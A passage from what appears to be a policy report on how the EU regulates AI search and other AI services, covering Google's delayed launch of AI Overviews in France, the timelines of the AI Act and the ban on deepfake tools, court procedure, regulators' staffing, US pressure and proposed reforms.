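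Language explains little of the delay. Ireland didn't get AI Overviews until March 2025, though the feature had worked in English since the previous May. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands AI Overviews To More EU Regions* (2025) reports that Belgium got it that same month, in English only. Google was therefore willing to launch in a country before it supported the main local languages, and could have done the same in France. Visitors to France also lost the summaries, because Google decides who sees them by physical location.

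Sébastien Missoffe, who runs Google France, told AFP that regulatory hurdles had kept the features out of France and that Google believed it had cleared them, according to Shopifreaks (2026). He may well be right, but outsiders can't check because Google has published no technical or legal explanation for the delay, as PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* notes. Legal risk in general did not stop Google from launching AI Overviews in eight EU countries one week after the Commission issued preliminary findings against its search engine under the Digital Markets Act.

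France differs from its neighbours mainly in how strictly it enforces "neighbouring rights", which require platforms to pay for reusing news. In March 2024, the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about licensing deals with publishers. In early July 2026, Google wrote to tell French publishers that AI summaries would count towards these payments. Two days before the launch, it published instructions for its new opt-out. This sequence suggests that the obstacle in France was payment and consent for the press, and had little to do with wrong answers.

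If Google was using the delay to bargain, it launched before publishers had agreed. *Google says it compensates French press for use in AI Overviews* (Hirst, 2026) reports that publishers said Google had launched without permission to use their articles and had broken promises to the competition authority. Google replied that it had told publishers how it would pay them and was surprised by their complaint.

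Google had also tried to strengthen its position before the first EU launches. Heise's *Fewer clicks on the web?* reports that, a week before those launches, the company published an experiment in which removing European news from search results had "no measurable impact" on its revenue. Publishers took this as a show of force.

Commercial motives are harder to detect. A company might hold back a feature because it is expensive to run or threatens advertising income, but publicly blame "regulatory hurdles". Meta did mention the quality of its product when it held back its assistant.

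### Was the later version safer?

There is little sign that Europeans received a more cautious product. Deda (2026), in *AI Overviews just launched in France*, tested 100,000 French search terms for the marketing-software company SE Ranking and found AI Overviews on 52.63% of them within four weeks of the launch. PPC Land reports that another company had found them on roughly 20% of German search terms. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different lists of terms, but the French launch was evidently not a small first stage.

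Judging by Oumi's tests, the answers became more accurate while France waited. But Google made these improvements for users elsewhere and would presumably have made them without a French delay. The first EU countries waited ten months for the feature, and it still had serious faults when it arrived. The misleading answers about liver tests came to light in January 2026, ten months after those countries got the feature. No public test seems to compare the American version of May 2024 with the one that reached Europe, so the number of early errors Google had corrected by then is unknown.

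A country that waits for a launch can benefit from mistakes found elsewhere, but only if other countries go first and someone publishes the mistakes.

The delay helped French publishers more than French users. In Germany, the search-data company SISTRIX estimated that AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 265 million a month, according to PPC Land. If the effect in France would have been even roughly similar, the delay probably preserved more than a billion visits to websites. French publishers also had an opt-out at launch, whereas German publishers had gone without one for more than a year. But the opt-out applies to a whole website, only some owners have access to it so far, and controls for single pages are due in March 2027.

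French users seem to have lost little from the delay. In May 2026, someone asked on Google's help forum why AI Overviews had disappeared in France, and by the launch 68 others had marked that they had the same question. That suggests low demand, though it is a very rough measure. Agarwal and Sen's American volunteers also found information no more easily with the summaries. French users who wanted AI answers during the delay could still get them from ChatGPT.

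### A delay designed as an experiment

A regulator can learn about a product from a delay only if someone decides beforehand what to measure and what result would end the delay. No outsider knew what had to happen before Google would launch in France, so no outsider could check whether it had happened. Italy's order against ChatGPT did set conditions for lifting it, but OpenAI could meet them without reducing ChatGPT's mistakes, so the regulator learned nothing about accuracy.

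Researchers have still learned from uneven launches that nobody designed for research, as in the Wikipedia study. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applies the same method to an AI writing tool, with Australia as the comparison for the United States, Britain and Canada. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not make the petitions more successful. A company that measured only usage could easily have judged the tool a success.

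A regulator could plan such a comparison for AI search. Suppose 12 EU countries take part, each with a language of its own. Austria would be a poor choice because Austrians also read German newspapers. A lottery assigns six countries to an early group and six to a late group, which gets the feature six months later. The lottery stops the company from starting where it expects the best results. The regulator then compares what happens to visits to news sites:

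effect = change in the early group − change in the late group

If visits fall by 10% in the early group and 3% in the late one, the estimated effect is a loss of seven percentage points. This assumes that visits would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both groups, so the regulator should collect several months of figures before the launch to check whether they normally do.

Twelve countries is a small sample, however many people live in them. Elections, strikes and sports events also affect news traffic. If these events typically make a country's result vary by five percentage points, the margin of error with six countries in each group is about six points either way. The comparison could therefore miss a 5% fall like the one on English Wikipedia.

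The experiment therefore also needs to compare users within the early countries. Keeping a random one in 20 of them on plain links would give a precise estimate of lost clicks, and volunteers from both groups could answer the same health questions. Comparing countries would still be necessary to estimate effects on publishers' income and staff, which can't be measured from individual users' results.

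The company and the regulator would have to agree on the conditions for expansion before the first country gets the feature. For example, the late group might get the feature after six months unless serious errors exceed a set limit in any language, or users with AI answers do worse on health questions than users with links. The regulator might have 30 days to assess the results, and the expansion would go ahead unless it objected. The experiment can't determine how many lost visits to newspapers are acceptable, so legislators would have to set that limit.

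Google already does much of the practical work of staging a rollout. It says in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that it is gradually extending the feature to more users, languages and regions. People in Germany, Italy and Spain noticed AI Overviews in their results before the official launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overviews In Germany, Switzerland, Italy & More*. But outsiders lack the data. In April 2025, a senior Google manager suggested that AI Overviews had increased the number of searches, which could also help publishers, but would not disclose click rates, saying they were constantly changing, Heise reports. A regulator would need a legal right to those figures, broken down by country and model version.

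## What slows the EU down, and what would speed it up?

Giving regulators new powers takes legislation, and the AI Act's rules on models took more than five years to become enforceable. Authorities also need time to use the laws they already have, because companies have a right to defend themselves, specialists are scarce, and the US government objects when the EU penalises American companies. A remedy for one of these causes of delay may not help with the others.

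### Five years for one law, nine months for another

| Step | AI Act rules on general-purpose models | Ban on AI tools for sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act, without rules on these models | March 2026: the Council and Parliament add the ban to a pending law |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Law in force | August 2024 | Late July 2026 |
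| Companies must comply | August 2025 | 2 December 2026 |
| Authorities can enforce | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Total | 5 years and 3 months | About 9 months |

The AI Act was slow partly because its subject changed during the negotiations. ChatGPT opened to the public 19 months after the Commission's proposal, and legislators then had to agree on rules for the models behind it. They also chose some of the delay. Christoph recounts that the Act took effect in phases, and that the Commission could not enforce the model rules until two years after the Act entered into force.

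The deepfake ban moved much faster, although it wasn't in the Commission's November 2025 proposal for the omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act. The Council and Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions the following March, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, and Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the ban to the Grok scandal.

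It helped that the omnibus was already under negotiation and had a deadline. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* notes that one of its main purposes was to postpone rules on high-risk systems that would otherwise have started on 2 August, and that legislators intended to adopt it before then. It also helped that hardly anyone defended the deepfake tools. A rule delaying AI search would have far more opponents, including Google and perhaps many of its users, so nine months is probably close to the fastest the EU could adopt one.

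The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it foreseeably does so and the provider hasn't taken adequate safety measures. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

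*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began to apply. These sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. A site with good safeguards could stay online without breaking the ban, but these sites seem unlikely to have them. When Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photo, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test couldn't prove a breach because the photo showed no real person, but the sites seemed to rely mainly on asking users to confirm that they had consent.

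The Commission formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop nudification tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026). National authorities are probably responsible for some of the sites themselves. The AI Office has exclusive powers over a system if its provider also made the model, but at least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which comes from Alibaba. Austria had not yet named an authority to oversee such sites, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, though authorities had known since May that it was coming.

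### How much time do procedural rights take?

Before an EU institution decides against a company, it normally has to explain its objections, show the company the evidence and consider the reply. The decision must also be proportionate, meaning that it suits its purpose, no milder measure would be as effective, and the burden on the company isn't excessive for the benefit. An official who wants to suspend AI answers about medicines therefore has to explain why a warning above the answers wouldn't be enough.

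These rights account for little of the delay in ordinary cases. The DSA guarantees a company only 14 days to answer preliminary findings, yet the Commission fined X nearly 17 months after sending it such findings. Companies ask for more time and argue over which documents are confidential, but officials also spend months collecting evidence and writing a decision that can withstand a court challenge.

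A company that challenges a decision must normally obey it in the meantime. Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court dismisses TikTok's request for interim measures* explains that EU courts presume the institutions' acts are lawful. A judge can suspend an act under Articles 278 and 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union if the company shows that its case has some merit at first sight and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge also weighs the company's interests against the public's. In the TikTok case, the court refused to suspend the DMA duties of ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

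Amazon had more success, delaying one of its duties under the DSA for six months. In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online shop as a very large online platform, which required Amazon to publish a register of its advertisements. The president of the General Court suspended that duty on 27 September. The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice annulled the suspension on 27 March 2024, Agence Europe reports. It considered the public interest in the DSA's aims more important than Amazon's commercial interests. Amazon's other duties under the DSA continued during the suspension.

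Google tried the same thing in September 2026, asking the court to suspend the order to share search data with rivals, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). It warned of "irreversible harm", according to the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The request was apparently still pending in early December.

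An order to suspend AI answers would probably hold up better in court than the data-sharing order, because Google can switch a feature back on but can't take back data once a rival has it. While the feature was off, Google would mostly lose money, which judges seldom treat as irreparable harm.

The courts' pace also tends to favour the Commission, because an order usually stays in force while judges consider a request to suspend it. On 10 May 2026, Poland asked the Court of Justice to suspend the EU's decision to provisionally apply a trade agreement with the South American Mercosur countries. The court refused 142 days later (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application*, 2026), and the agreement applied throughout.

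Full judgments take much longer. The General Court did not rule on Meta's September 2023 designation as a gatekeeper until June 2026. It annulled the designation only for Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace* (2026). A company that fails to get a suspension may therefore spend years under an order that turns out to be unlawful. This is a real drawback of acting early and a good reason to put an end date on every emergency order.

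### Too few people to test the answers

The Commission unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that the DSA team could draw on a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases, and that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. Recent staff numbers for the DSA teams and budgets for either group are hard to find, so it is unclear how much money the Commission would need to close the staffing gap.

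Thirty-six people are enough to send questions and prepare an interim order, but they would struggle to test a search feature. Suppose one person can check 50 answers a day. Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a grave error requires checking about 30,000 answers, or 600 days of work for one person. The whole unit would need nearly 17 working days and could do nothing else in that time. At the pace of Google's model releases in the autumn of 2026, a new model might be out by the time the unit finished, and the unit would have to repeat the test.

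National authorities also lack experience. Ireland's AI office was five months old when the deepfake ban began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU.

More staff would not speed up every case. The Commission got TikTok Lite's reward scheme suspended in a week, and Italy's Garante acted against DeepSeek in two days. In both cases the company had failed to supply something the authority was entitled to see, and it takes very few people to establish that.

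### Has American pressure changed decisions?

In August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. That December, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, who as a commissioner had helped write the DSA and oversee its early enforcement. The US Justice Department has since asked to support X in its court case against the fine.

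The best evidence that such pressure works is a short delay in fining Google. In early September 2025, the press reported that the Commission had put off a fine over Google's advertising business after the EU's trade commissioner objected. The EU was then waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion later that week, so the pressure seems to have delayed the decision by only a few days.

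Other decisions went ahead under similar threats. On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA while Washington was preparing new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890 million fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The fine included the €460 million for favouring its own services in search, with the rest for restricting app developers. Within three months that summer, the Commission also ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, told Google to share its search data and designated ChatGPT.

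The size of the July fine is weak evidence that the Commission kept it low to avoid a political fight. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would be more than €30 billion. The July fine was less than 3% of that maximum, but authorities rarely fine anyone close to the maximum.

On the public record, American pressure has sometimes affected the timing of the Commission's decisions, but it hasn't stopped the Commission from taking decisions that American companies strongly opposed. Published decisions don't show which cases officials chose not to open or which demands they softened beforehand, though internal documents might.

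### What would the main reforms require?

| Reform | New legislation? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period after a risk assessment | Yes | Later launches, and an advantage for services the Commission hasn't designated |
| Published criteria for "critical impact" | No | Companies can design features to stay just outside the criteria |
| Standing audit teams | Only for compulsory tests before launch | Money and scarce specialists |
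| One procedure across the laws | Yes, and perhaps a treaty change | Answers given for one purpose could support a fine for another |
| AI Forensics' proposals | For some of them | Risks to trade secrets and users' privacy |

Under the DSA, a company can launch a feature on the day it finishes the assessment. Legislators could make the company wait, say, 30 working days after sending its report to the Commission, and let the launch go ahead if the Commission doesn't object in that time. EU merger control already works much like this. Companies must notify the Commission of large mergers and wait for clearance. The first review normally takes 25 working days, and a merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline.

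The Commission was still reviewing Google's assessment of AI Overviews more than four months after the launch, so a wait of 30 working days would have ended long before the review did. During the wait, officials could notice an obvious gap and ask about it, but could hardly test the feature properly without more staff. The rule would also have to exempt routine model updates, since a newer model might replace each one before its six-week wait ended.

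A waiting period could also be unfair to some competitors. If it had applied only to designated services, it would have delayed AI Overviews in March 2025 but not ChatGPT search, which the Commission designated only 17 months later. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the rule as soon as a company reports more than 45 million users, even if the Commission is still deciding how to classify the service.

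Until the law changes, the Commission can ask companies to wait. Ireland's data protection authority got Google to delay Bard's launch by about a month this way. In an open DSA case, the Commission could also accept a company's promise to wait before its next launch and make it binding, though only on that company.

A national government would have trouble introducing its own waiting period. EU law requires governments to give notice of many draft rules on online services and observe a standstill period before adopting them. *EU pauses national social media bans for a year, starting with Austria* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU imposed a one-year freeze on Austria's ban on social media for children under 14. Austria called it "unacceptable for Brussels to block member states". A national law to pause AI search could be delayed in the same way.

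### Guidelines and audit teams

The Commission could publish guidelines on "critical impact" without changing the DSA. The guidelines might list the changes that qualify, such as any function that puts AI-written answers above the links, any extension of those answers to health or voting, and any new model that changes more than a set share of answers in a standard test. They would not bind the courts, and a company could keep a change just below a numerical limit. But they would make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know an assessment was due.

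Standing audit teams would mostly need money. The DSA already lets the Commission appoint outside experts and auditors to monitor designated services, and the Commission charges those services a yearly supervision fee. A permanent team could keep test questions ready in all 24 official languages and have evidence within days of a launch. For fairness, the team should let the company see and dispute the grades given to its answers before the Commission relies on them, which might add a week or two. Forcing a company to hand over an unreleased version for testing would probably require new legislation.

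Some tests also need legal protection. Mantzarlis avoided photos of real people because using them without consent would have repeated the harm. He suggests protected testing with images donated for the purpose. Questions about medicine doses or polling dates don't raise this problem.

### One procedure for all the laws?

A company that launches AI search in the EU may have to answer similar questions from data protection, DSA, AI Act and competition officials. A single procedure could give these officials one shared set of documents, one hearing and one timetable. It is also the hardest of these reforms to achieve. The EU treaties require independent authorities to supervise data protection, so legislators could not simply give the Commission the job of enforcing the GDPR.

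The Commission could more easily combine cases under the laws that it enforces itself. At present it needs the company's consent to use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case. Removing that requirement would save time in an emergency, but it would also give companies a reason to volunteer less, because a frank answer to a safety question might later be used in a case that could lead to a fine. A reasonable compromise would be to allow sharing only for interim measures and require officials to request the documents again before they impose a penalty.

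### AI Forensics' proposals

Çetin and colleagues want the Commission to clarify which DSA duties apply to AI search and how they affect a provider's liability. They also ask for joint guidance on the DSA and the AI Act that divides responsibility between the company that makes a model and the one that builds it into a search service.

Guidance of this kind needs no new legislation and could fill existing gaps. In its February 2025 transparency report, Microsoft argued that Bing's AI features do not generally carry out "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users don't supply the answers and Bing doesn't host them. If that is right, DSA rules written for removing users' posts may not apply to false AI answers.

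The group's other main proposals go further. They would require AI search companies to disclose what is in their training data, how they shape the model's behaviour, and how they choose and credit sources. They would also give independent researchers structured access to data on how people use the services and how well the safeguards work. Researchers can already request some of this data from designated services under the DSA, but extending that right to smaller services would require new legislation. However, usage data can reveal people's illnesses and money problems, and a detailed account of how a service picks sources would help people who want to manipulate it.

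These proposals would mainly help outsiders find faults after a launch, and none would make a company wait before launching. Better evidence could also help the Commission justify an interim measure.

### The case for fewer rules and later deadlines

Many companies and their lawyers think the EU has too many rules and introduces them too early. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents the omnibus as a response to late technical standards, unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. Companies can't easily prove that they meet a requirement before the standard explaining it is finished. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gives a similar reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI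 rules* welcomes the extra time for businesses to study the guidelines.

The Commission originally wanted those rules to start only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they could again arrive before the standards are ready.

For AI search, this argument works better against vague duties than against short, definite ones. A company can plan much better for a wait of 30 working days than for a duty that depends on what the Commission later considers "critical". Europeans also waited about ten months for AI Overviews, though no rule required it, and in France Google blamed regulatory hurdles. Clearer rules might therefore bring some launches forward even if they added a check.

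Postponement has its critics, and *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (Dhulia, 2026) describes the amended AI Act as "watered-down". Postponement can also give companies a reason to launch early and leave a system's design alone, even if a change would make the system safer. Under the omnibus, a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling it under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. AI search isn't high-risk, so this exemption doesn't cover it, but legislators who introduced a waiting period would also have to decide how to treat features that people already use.
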